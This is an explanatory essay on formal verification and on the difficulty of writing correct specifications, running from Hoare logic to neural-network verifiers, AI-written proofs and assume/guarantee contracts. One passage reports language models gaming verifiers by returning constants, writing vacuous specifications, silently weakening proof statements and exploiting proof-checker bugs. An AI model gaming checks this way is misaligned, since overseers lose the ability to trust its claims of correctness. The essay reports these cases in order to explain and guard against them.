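# Formal verification of complex real-world systems: the problem of specifying what they should do

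## What a formal proof about a program establishes

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, meets a specification. Engineers use it on processor designs, compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic code, where one rare fault can be very expensive. A *specification* is a precise, checkable statement of what the system must or must not do. The *implementation* is what actually runs, which for software is the executable code. A *proof* is a series of statements, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, that ends with the claim that the implementation meets the specification. The proof covers every input the specification allows, including those nobody thought to test.

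Much of the notation goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Its central device, the Hoare triple, now usually appears as

{P} C {Q}

where C is a program. P is the *precondition*, a condition on the values of the variables before C starts, and Q is the *postcondition*, a condition on their values afterwards. In words: if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true when it finishes. If P is false at the start, the triple gives no information at all. The words "and C finishes" matter too, because a program that runs forever satisfies every postcondition. To rule that out, a programmer has to prove termination separately, usually by naming a quantity that shrinks at every step and cannot shrink forever.

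Hoare's worked example divides non-negative whole numbers by repeated subtraction. To divide x by y, the program sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0. Then, as long as y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y. The number of rounds depends on x and y, so stepping through the loop can't prove this for all inputs. Hoare instead uses an *invariant*, a condition that is true before the loop and that each round preserves. Here the invariant is x = r + y × q, which is true at the start because r is x and q is 0. Each round subtracts y from r and adds y to y × q, so the sum stays the same. The invariant is therefore still true when the loop stops, and the loop stops only when r < y, which is the other half of the postcondition.

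The formal version takes twelve lines, but it does not prove that the program terminates. The precondition is "true", so y may be 0. In that case each pass subtracts nothing and the loop never stops, yet the triple still holds. Hoare acknowledged that the property proved was necessary but not sufficient for correctness, and that his rules gave no basis for proving termination.

### What a sorting routine has to do

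Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, and gives it the postcondition that no element of the output is larger than the one after it. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two elements that could be out of order. The proof takes one line, and a proof checker accepts it.

Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out a program that always returns the empty list, but still allows one that writes 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n. The University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* uses that program to show what is wrong with "the array is in order" as a postcondition. The specification also has to relate the numbers in the output to those in the input, for example by requiring both to have the same members. F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial for a programming language with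 a built-in prover, proves the quicksort algorithm correct against "in order, with the same members". It describes this specification as deliberately a bit weak, since a routine could keep one copy of a repeated number and drop the rest. Adding the length requirement back doesn't help much, because a routine can make up the length with extra copies of another member. Requiring each number to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input rules out both errors, because the output must then be a permutation of the input.

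| Postcondition | A program that meets it | Its output for the input 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return nothing | (empty) |
| … and has the input's length | Write 1, 2, 3, … | 1, 2, 3 |
| … and has the input's members | Keep one copy of each, pad with the smallest | 1, 1, 3 |
| … and has each number as often as the input | Sort | 1, 3, 3 |

Every row is a true theorem about its program, and a checker that rejected any of them would be faulty.

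For plain numbers, the specification in the last row allows only one output for each input, so it is complete as a description of the result: it rejects every incorrect output. It doesn't limit how long the routine may take or how much memory it may use. Records can need a further clause. If a clerk sorts customers by surname, some users need two customers called Smith to stay in their earlier order and would call any other result wrong, so the specification must require this. A specification is sound if it rejects no correct behaviour, and where nobody cares about the order of the Smiths, the added clause makes it unsound by rejecting correct routines. Neither the code nor the logic can determine whether users need the clause.

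Weak specifications also turn up outside classrooms. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training language models to write programs that pass a verifier. In one task the postcondition required only that the returned value not be negative, and programs that returned a constant could pass postconditions this weak. In *SpecRL* (2026), the models write the specifications themselves. Training has to give zero reward for "ensures true", a postcondition that every result meets, and "requires false", a precondition that no input meets, because both pass verification and could otherwise score higher than an honest attempt that fails. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) is otherwise enthusiastic about proving with AI, but warns that models can silently weaken the statement they have to prove.

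People make the same kind of mistake even without a reward to chase. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of mathematical problems written for the proof assistant Lean. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of these a machine could certify the defect, for instance by finding a counterexample or showing that the hypotheses contradict each other. One formal statement omitted half of the original problem, the part that asked when equality occurs. A specification can also be wrong without being weak. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) found a wrong rounding constant in libcrux, a verified cryptographic library. The error was in the mathematical definition that served as the standard of correctness for one decompression step, so code proved to match that definition would compute the wrong function.

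### Three ways of checking, and what each leaves to trust

*Model checking* works on a model of the design, made up of the states the system can be in and the moves between them. The specification is a formula in temporal logic, which adds "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, as in "the two sets of lights at this crossing are never both green". An algorithm examines the reachable states to check whether the formula holds. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, emphasize that when it fails, the method produces a counterexample, a run leading to the fault that engineers can use for debugging. The process is automatic, but Clarke, in a talk also titled *Model Checking*, limits it to systems that have finitely many states or can be abstracted to finitely many. Even a finite number of states can quickly become unmanageable, since ten components with ten states each can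 have ten billion combinations. The user has to trust the model checker's code and, usually the bigger worry, the model. If the model of a power switch leaves out the possibility that the switch sticks, the result doesn't cover that case.

*Automatic solvers* work on the code itself. The programmer writes the precondition and postcondition next to the code and adds what *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls proof annotations, such as invariants and termination measures. A tool translates the code and annotations into logical formulas, and the solver looks for values that would make one of them false. If no such values can exist, the program meets its specification. If the solver fails to find a proof, the program may still be correct. In the F* tutorial, the quicksort proof succeeds with the comparison written in one notation and fails with it written in another,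 although the two mean the same thing. With this method, the user trusts the translation into formulas and the solver, which may be hundreds of thousands of lines of highly tuned code. Some solvers reduce how much code the user has to trust by producing a *certificate*, a mathematical object that shows the property holds and is easier to check than to find. A separate program of a few thousand lines can then check it.

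*Proof assistants* such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle handle much richer statements but need more help. A person, or now often an AI model, writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks it, so nobody has to trust the person or model that found the proof. This design follows what *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, calls the de Bruijn criterion, which requires the tool to produce proof objects that a small kernel can verify. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) divides what must still be trusted into the underlying logic (the trusted theory base) and the program that implements it (the trusted code base).

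The code trusted to check proofs does have bugs. In July 2026 a release note from Lean (2026) announced a fix for a kernel flaw that let a malicious program obtain a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a bogus proof about the Collatz conjecture that used the flaw also got past a week-old version of an independently written checker, because of a second, unrelated bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used an option that trusts the results of compiled code, rather than a flaw in the kernel. For one extreme input, Lean's logical definition of a text-slicing function gave an empty string but the compiled version gave the whole text, and that contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean did list the extra assumption among the proof's axioms.

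An ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger either flaw by accident, but an AI prover rewarded for accepted proofs may learn to exploit one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for one such prover had relied on a bug in an older version of Lean. Developers can fix these faults in particular programs, add independent checkers and test more thoroughly, but none of this corrects a wrong specification.

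### Verification, testing and validation

Testing runs a program on chosen inputs. Galois, a company that does formal verification commercially, compares testing with proof in its introduction *formal methods*. The example is a small function, used in a nuclear reactor, that should return "true" if a temperature reading is within the safe range. A tester tries some values inside the range, some outside and some at the boundary. The formal version attaches two clauses to the function, requiring it to return "true" for any reading below 2200 and "false" for any reading of 2200 or more. A tool can then prove that the function meets both for every number it could receive.

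*Validation* is checking that the specification describes what people want. (Usage varies, and Galois use "validate" for testing.) The reactor example needs validation because the proof doesn't show that 2200 is the right limit or that the sensor works. The function also has no lower limit, so it counts a reading of minus 500 as safe, even though that is below absolute zero in both Celsius and Fahrenheit and suggests a broken sensor. The proof still succeeds because the specification has no lower limit either.

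Testing remains useful after a proof, mostly for finding bugs in code the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent ran more than 105 million tests with automatically generated inputs on lean-zip, a compression library with machine-checked proofs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found one in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. It also found a crash in the part of the library that reads archive files, which had no specification. One of the library's main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. This theorem alone doesn't establish that the library makes files smaller, because a pair of programs that copy the file unchanged would also satisfy it.

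In pure mathematics, validation can be quick. When L. Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, in 175,187 machine-written files, a critic objected that a geometric condition deep inside it was defined as "True". Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, built the archive and confirmed the definition, but rejected the conclusion that it invalidated the proof. Empty intermediate steps do no harm if the kernel accepts the whole derivation. A reader has to inspect only the final statement, which was the standard one and a few lines long. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) collects everything a reader must check into 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the project.

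### Who writes the postcondition

A precondition and a postcondition together form the simplest kind of *contract*, which states what a component assumes about its environment and what it guarantees about its behaviour when those assumptions hold. Engineers have extended contracts to components that never finish and that run alongside others. A *behavioural contract* covers a whole system and states what it should do for its users and surroundings.

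Hoare wrote that the most important property of a program is whether it accomplishes its user's intentions, and that his method could be used only if someone could describe those intentions rigorously, as assertions about the values of variables. That condition has mattered more as proofs have become easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to automate proof writing, leaving the difficulty of knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. He is not very worried about this, because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. He is clearly right about a sorting routine, which can be specified in two clauses that mention only variables inside the program.

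A self-driving car should get its passengers home without endangering anyone, a power grid controller should maintain the electricity supply through a storm, and an AI agent with access to someone's email and bank account should do what that person would have wanted. These requirements are not yet assertions about the values of variables, and much of what they mention lies outside the machine. It is unclear who should write the postcondition Q for such systems, or how anyone would find out that a clause was missing.

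## Low-level properties and how far their proofs now scale

A *low-level property* is one that an engineer can state from the programming language or the number format alone, without knowing what the system is for. For example, the rules of C forbid a program from reading an eleventh element from a ten-element array, whether the program plays films or runs a pacemaker, so nobody has to write that postcondition.

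Memory safety can be specified without knowing what a program is for. It requires every read and write to fall inside a block of memory that the program has obtained and not yet released. The same is true of the absence of division by zero, at least for whole numbers, and mostly true of the absence of overflow. A signed 32-bit integer can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so an engineer needs to know only the format to state that no sum leaves this range. But unsigned numbers in C start again from zero when they pass their maximum, and some routines rely on that, so whether a particular wraparound is a mistake depends on what the programmer intended.

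The code determines some numeric ranges, but others require domain knowledge. If a table is declared with twelve elements, an index into it must lie between 0 and 11. The limit of 2200 in Galois's reactor example, however, had to come from someone who knew about reactors. A tool would prove both bounds in the same way, and the second proof need not be harder.

"No user reads another user's data" is only partly a low-level property. Part of it is memory safety. In the Heartbleed bug of 2014, web servers sent strangers up to 64 kilobytes of neighbouring memory, sometimes including other people's passwords, because the OpenSSL encryption library didn't check a length that the stranger had supplied. A proof of memory safety would have ruled that out. But a bank's website could still show account 1042 to anyone who types 1042 into the address bar, even if every memory access is legal. The property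 as a whole isn't low-level, because the C language doesn't define what a user is. Somebody has to specify who the users are, which data belongs to whom, and how to treat joint accounts, auditors and bank clerks.

Security researchers call the website's fault a logic bug, which means that the software breaks the implicit rules of how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A testing tool can recognize a crash in any program, but it can recognize a wrong balance only if it has the correct one to compare against.

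Low-level properties are still worth proving, because a single memory error can do as much damage as Heartbleed did, but they cover only some of a program's bugs. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes how AI agents copied 4,071 functions from CPython, the interpreter that runs almost all Python code, into Lean and produced 418 bug reports in the process. About 55 of those reports, or 13%, were of bugs that could crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

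### Proving an array index in bounds

*Interval analysis* is a standard way to prove low-level properties automatically. For each variable at each line, a tool computes a lowest and a highest value that the variable can't go beyond. Take an array `a` with ten elements, numbered 0 to 9:

```
1  i = 0
2  while i < 10:
3      a[i] = 7
4      i = i + 1
5  last = a[i - 1]
```

The analysis runs as follows.

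1. After line 1, i lies in [0, 0].
2. The program can reach line 2 from line 1 or from line 4. On the first pass only line 1 counts, so i is 0, the loop test succeeds, and line 4 raises i to 1.
3. Merging the two ways into line 2 now gives [0, 1]. Another round would give [0, 2], then [0, 3], and a loop that ran a billion times would need a billion rounds. The tool instead replaces the growing upper bound with infinity, a step called *widening*, and continues with [0, ∞).
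4. Inside the loop the test i < 10 has succeeded, which cuts the interval to [0, 9]. The index on line 3 is therefore in bounds.
5. Line 4 turns [0, 9] into [1, 10]. Merged with the 0 from line 1, this gives [0, 10] at line 2. That lies inside [0, ∞), so the widened interval was correct, and the tool can now replace it with the tighter [0, 10].
6. The loop ends only when i is at least 10. On line 5, i is therefore exactly 10 and the index is 9, which is in bounds.

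The interval [0, 10] is an invariant of the kind Hoare used for division, but the tool computes it automatically. It also shows that the addition on line 4 can't overflow. If the programmer types ≤ instead of < on line 2, the interval on line 3 becomes [0, 10], and the tool reports that the index may be 10, which is a real error.

The tool can also report errors that aren't there. If it had skipped the tightening in step 5, it would compute the interval [10, ∞) for i on line 5 and warn about a correct line. The intervals are sometimes too wide but never too narrow, so a program that passes without a warning is free of this kind of error. The analysis never depends on what the array is for.

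### Intervals in a neural network

The same arithmetic works on neural networks. Each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant, and often applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here is a layer with two inputs and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 2)

The score for label A is h₁, the score for label B is 7h₂, and the network outputs the label with the higher score. For the input (6, 4), h₁ is 16 and h₂ is 0, so the answer is A. Now suppose each input may be off by up to 1, so x₁ lies between 5 and 7 and x₂ between 3 and 5. Then 2x₁ + x₂ lies between 13 and 19. The sum x₁ − x₂ − 2 lies between −2 and 2, so after ReLU it lies between 0 and 2, and multiplying by 7 gives a score for B between 0 and 14.

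| x₁ | x₂ | Score for A | Score for B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 3 to 5 | 13 to 19 | 0 to 14 | None |
| 5 to 6 | 3 to 5 | 13 to 17 | 0 to 7 | Always A |
| 6 to 7 | 3 to 5 | 15 to 19 | 0 to 14 | Always A |

The first row doesn't prove that the answer is always A, because A's lowest score (13) is below B's highest (14). But A scores 13 only if x₁ is 5, and B scores 14 only if x₁ is 7, so these scores can't occur together. Intervals miss this because they don't record that both scores depend on the same x₁. Splitting the range of x₁ in two, as in the other rows, is enough to prove that the answer is always A. A's true score is always at least 3 higher than B's. Researchers call this splitting *branch and bound*, and the best verifiers combine it with tighter bounds than plain intervals.

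What the table proves is *local robustness*, the property that researchers most often check in image classifiers. Write f(x) for the label that the network gives to input x. The network is locally robust at x, for a distance ε, if

for every x′: if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then f(x′) = f(x).

In words, every input within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula. If the readings (6, 4) came from an object that is a B, the network gives the wrong answer for that input and every input near it, yet the proof in the table is still valid. A network that outputs A for everything is locally robust at every point for every ε.

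The formula can use the correct label instead of f(x), but then someone has to supply that label for each x. Test photographs come with labels, but the pictures a car's camera will take next year don't, which is partly why perception is so hard to specify. Choosing ε also requires more than knowing the number format. Changing each pixel by one brightness step out of 255 can't turn one road sign into another, but someone has to look at road signs to decide how large a change is still harmless.

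Splitting can take very long because, in the worst case, each split doubles the number of pieces, and a large network has many neurons to split on. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network could also be used to solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Solving a 3-SAT problem means deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "p or q or not r", holds. No known method solves all 3-SAT problems in a time that grows only as a power of their size.

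The network that encodes the clauses has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause above, it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)), which is 1 if the three terms add up to at least 1 and less otherwise. It adds up the results for all m clauses, then subtracts p − ReLU(2p − 1) for each variable p, which is zero when p is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output can reach m only if some choice of true and false satisfies every clause, so a verifier that can decide whether the output always stays below m can solve the 3-SAT problem. The networks that engineers train may still be much easier to verify than the ones built from 3-SAT problems, and the only way to find out is to try verifying them.

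### What verifiers could check in 2026

An annual competition compares tools for verifying neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on thirteen tools from eleven teams. Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a precondition on its inputs, a postcondition on its outputs and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organizers ran 3,618 instances, grouped into 30 benchmarks. A year earlier, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reported on eight teams and 25 benchmarks.

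α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, came first. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months by having Claude Code write it, came second. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third. A deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple came ninth. It searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property by computing bounds without splitting, first with one method and then with an optimized version of that method. Its developer entered it partly to show which benchmarks have become too easy.

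The benchmarks vary enormously in size. A network's parameters are the weights and constants that training sets.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Property checked | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Controls a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The controller is stable within a region | 80 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises an aircraft on avoiding a collision | 13,000 | Ten rules that relate advice to the situation | 186 |
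| ViT | Classifies small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness, each pixel changing by up to 1/255 | 200 |
| ml4acopf | Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Violations of physical limits stay within a tolerance | 69 |
| Traffic signs | Classifies road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Local robustness at five distances | 45 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies photographs | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one and 150,528 pixel values | 18 |

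The largest network is half a million times the size of the smallest, but parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. If only one pixel of a photograph can change, a verifier has very little to split, even if the network is huge. The ViT networks are small versions of the transformer, the design behind language models. The α,β-CROWN team, which built the benchmark, made them shallow and narrow because transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear function and are harder to bound. The team also removed the images on which an attack succeeded and those that a simple method could already verify, which left the difficult cases in between.

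Some of these classifiers are often wrong. The two ViT networks label about 60% and 62% of test images correctly, and one of the three traffic-sign networks misclassifies almost one in five German signs. A verifier can prove local robustness around a misclassified sign just as well as around any other.

The oldest standard example in the field, ACAS Xu, is rather different. It is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its benchmark has 45 networks that choose between "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. One of the ten properties requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards this one. This fails the test for a low-level property, since writing it requires knowing what the five numbers stand for. People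 could write it fairly easily because engineers had already reduced the situation in the sky to those numbers. The property covers only the network's advice, and whether the aircraft stay apart also depends on how accurate the inputs are and how each aircraft then flies.

The power-grid properties come from physics. Power flowing into each junction must equal power flowing out, and lines, generators and voltages must stay within their limits. These properties are a first part of what a grid controller should guarantee, but the check covers only one prediction at a time, not how the grid behaves over the course of a storm. The proposers also note that the input changes they test don't exactly follow physical laws.

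A "proved" result from one of these tools may not guarantee that the property holds when the network runs. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs in rounded arithmetic, so the two can produce different labels very close to a boundary. For 2026 the organizers tightened the rules, and the input of a counterexample must now meet the precondition exactly. If its output meets the violation condition only to within 0.0001, the tool gets its points but can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise that doesn't remove the problem. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds after sampling many inputs, which its developer acknowledges isn't a proof.

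### The falling cost of proof

The change has been much larger for ordinary software. The usual reference point is seL4, a microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system, which controls other programs' access to memory and the processor). According to Kleppmann, verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. CompCert, a verified C compiler, needed eight lines of proof per line of compiler code, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

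Those 20 person-years went into proving more than the absence of crashes. The kernel has a *functional specification*, a formal description of how it responds to each request from a program, including which objects it creates or deletes, which permissions it passes on and which error it returns. The theorem states that the C code never behaves in a way the specification rules out, and memory safety follows from this. Before the proof could start, somebody had to decide what each request should do.

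AI first made proofs less work for experts. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Claude Code was new, reports that the tool could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed an expert as a "project manager".

For low-level properties, tools can also generate the statements to prove. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes an effort to verify the code that comes with the Rust language. Volunteers wrote contracts for individual functions by hand, but by around October 2025 growth in these contracts had levelled off with only a small fraction of the library covered. A team at Amazon Web Services then built Autoharness, which lists every eligible function in a package and calls each one with inputs that stand for all possible values, while a model checker looks for errors. Coverage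 rose by an order of magnitude. Nobody has to specify what each function is for, because the language determines which events count as errors.

The largest such project so far appeared in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the formal-methods company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs cover 239 entry points, each a small test program that passes input to part of a library. For each one, the theorem is that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The conditions are narrow:

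- The input is smaller than 64 megabytes.
- The program runs in a single thread, so the theorem doesn't cover errors that arise when two threads write to the same memory.
- The program has a fixed memory budget and includes all the library code it needs in one file.
- It runs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux.

Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The properties came from test programs that people had already written for OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. All 123 libraries belong to the project. Anthropic turned the outcomes that the tests expect into formal statements. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes this conversion as automatic. The people who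 wrote the tests had therefore chosen the properties, usually without thinking about proof.

A proof that no assertion fails can establish a lot about one library and very little about another, depending on what the tests assert. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code and that stops the program if it is false. If a test compresses some data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the theorem covers part of what the library is meant to do. If a test only calls the library and checks for crashes, the theorem would hold even for a decompressor that turned every file into zeros.

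OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proof, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is around 33 lines per instruction, so AI has made long proofs practical rather than making proofs shorter. Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Claude patched the bugs it found, so for some libraries the theorem is about the patched code.

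AI has clearly cut the labour by a very large factor, but the few weeks spent on 123 libraries can't be compared directly with the 20 person-years spent on one kernel, because the two theorems differ too much. Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and these two projects are a good example. The choice of RISC-V also matters, because most phones and servers use other processors, which run different machine code compiled from the same source. Work on those processors has begun. Leip (2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most servers, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

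Some functional properties can now be proved with little effort too. OpenNET reports that, in the same project as the 123 libraries, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published document that defines the zlib format. Conformance to the RFC is a functional property, like the one proved for seL4, and engineers had agreed on the RFC decades earlier.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, went further and proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, in the form that runs on ARM processors. One of them is forward secrecy, which means roughly that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. No programming language defines this property. Cryptographers had spent years working out precise definitions of it, and people still had to guide the AI agent that wrote the specifications.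 Prover agents then worked without human help and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean's kernel checked. The theorems rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor description that no proof covers. People have to judge whether those lines are right, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this judgement is now the bottleneck.

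## Behavioural contracts and how they combine

A specification for a whole car or power grid would be too large for anyone to judge, so engineers divide the system into components and write a contract for each. Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* that a proof about a whole system must be redone after even a tiny change to one component. With contracts, engineers recheck only the component they changed.

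The standard definitions come from Benveniste and colleagues' *Contracts for System Design* (2018). A *behaviour* is one complete run, with a value for every variable at every moment, including variables in the surroundings such as temperature. A contract is a pair

C = (A, G)

where A, the assumption, is the set of behaviours in which the environment does what the component needs, and G, the guarantee, is the set in which the component does its job. The component M is itself a set, containing every behaviour it allows. It satisfies the contract if

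M ∩ A ⊆ G

This means that every behaviour of M that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. If a behaviour does not meet the assumption, the contract does not restrict it, just as a Hoare triple requires nothing when its precondition is false. Replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A means all behaviours outside A, therefore does not change which components satisfy the contract. Researchers call this the *saturated* form and prefer it because it shortens the formulas that follow.

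A contract C₁ *refines* C₂ if A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂. C₁ then assumes less and guarantees more, so a component built to C₁ can replace one built to C₂. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) uses the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, to prove that C₁ refines C₂ exactly when every component that satisfies C₁ also satisfies C₂ and every environment that suits C₂ also suits C₁.

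The *composition* of two contracts describes the system made by connecting their components:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined contract's guarantee is both components' guarantees together. If its assumption were only A₁ ∩ A₂, the outside world would have to ensure things that the components already ensure for each other. The second half of the formula removes that requirement, so the outside world has to supply only what is still missing once both guarantees hold. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the result as the strongest contract that a system is sure to satisfy when each component meets its own.

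### A robot, a wall and some dust

Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a wall. Its true distance from the wall is d metres, and its sensor gives a reading r. Once a second the controller checks r. If r is more than 2, the robot moves forward r − 2 metres or 1 metre, whichever is less. Otherwise it stays where it is. The wheels carry out the controller's commands exactly.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
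|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dust never exceeds 5 milligrams per cubic metre | r is always within 0.3 of d |
| Controller | r is always within 0.5 of d, and d starts at 1.5 or more | d is always at least 1.5 |

The controller's contract is easy to prove. A move covers at most r − 2 metres, so the new distance is at least d − (r − 2), which equals 2 − (r − d). The assumption limits r − d to 0.5, so the new distance is at least 1.5. If the robot stays put, the distance doesn't change.

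In the composition, the sensor's 0.3 lies within the controller's 0.5, so the clause about readings is no longer needed. The composed contract assumes that the dust stays below the limit and that the robot starts at least 1.5 metres from the wall, and it guarantees that the robot never gets closer than that. Its users don't need to know about r or how the sensor works.

A new sensor that tolerates 8 milligrams of dust and errs by at most 0.2 would refine the old contract. If it erred by up to 0.4 instead, it would not refine the contract, but the controller would still work with it. Engineers find out what the controller needs by computing a *quotient*, the least demanding contract for a missing component that still lets the whole system meet its target. Here the quotient requires an error of at most 0.5 whenever the dust is within its limit.

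Suppose the owner moves the robot to a cement works and deletes the dust limit from the system's contract, but changes nothing else. Thick dust makes the sensor read 2.5 metres too long.

| True distance | Reading | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0 | | |

The robot hits the wall on its fourth move, yet both components satisfy their contracts, because the sensor guarantees nothing in thick dust and the controller guarantees nothing when the reading is that bad. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes an algorithm that traces such failures backwards. In its example, a system outputs 3 when the limit is 2. The component that produced the 3 assumed an input of at most 5 but received 7, so the algorithm rules it out and checks the component that should have kept that input to 3 or less. In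 the cement works, the same search would lead from the controller to the sensor, then to the dust, and finally to the deleted assumption.

Combining contracts can also reveal assumptions that nobody wrote down. In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) used software to combine contracts for an automatic emergency brake. The supervisor component commands a speed that depends on the distance to an obstacle. The vehicle component assumes that this speed is at least 2 metres per second whenever the car is to keep moving, but the supervisor may command a lower speed when the obstacle is between 15 and 20 metres away. The software took under a second to find the missing condition, which is that the obstacle must be at least 20 metres away when no warning is active.

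But the warnings cover only distances up to 15 metres, so the composed contract assumes that no obstacle is ever between 15 and 20 metres away. A car that approaches an obstacle slowly has to pass through that range. The contract is mathematically correct, but an engineer who reads it should change the supervisor.

### Statements that a range check can't express

The robot's contract has an obvious gap, because a controller that never moves also satisfies it. To require progress, the contract has to mention time. In *linear temporal logic*, one of the logics that model checkers use, □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". Here is a typical formula:

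□(call → ◇(d ≤ 2.5))

This formula means that whenever someone calls the robot to the wall, the robot is within 2.5 metres of it at that moment or later. The controller above satisfies this as long as its readings are within 0.5 of the true values. Formulas can also specify the order of events. For example, (¬unload) U (d ≤ 2.5) means that the robot doesn't unload until it is within 2.5 metres, and that it does get there. Researchers have written some traffic rules in the same notation.

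Such formulas are easy to get slightly wrong. The formula about calls contains no deadline, so a robot satisfies it however late it arrives, and no test of finite length can refute it. Narter and colleagues found a subtler problem in an earlier specification of the emergency brake. It assumed that the road would be free of urgent hazards infinitely often, and free of milder ones infinitely often. Both can be true while the two kinds of hazard alternate forever and the car never moves. They had to assume instead that the road would be free of both at the same time, infinitely often.

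Sensors sometimes fail, so "always" is often too strong, and a realistic guarantee might be

P(every reading in an hour is within 0.5 of d) ≥ 0.999

Gössler, Xu and Girault (2012), in *Probabilistic Contracts for Component-based Design*, proposed contracts of this kind, and *ScenicProver* (2025) gives rules for combining contracts when some components are learned from data. If a robot needs two such sensors and each fails in at most one hour in a thousand, one or both fail in at most two hours in a thousand, however the failures are related. If the robot needs only one of the two and the failures are independent, the figures can be multiplied, so both sensors fail in at most one hour in a million. But if the same dust blinds both sensors, both may fail in one hour in a thousand, so the contract has to list independence among its assumptions.

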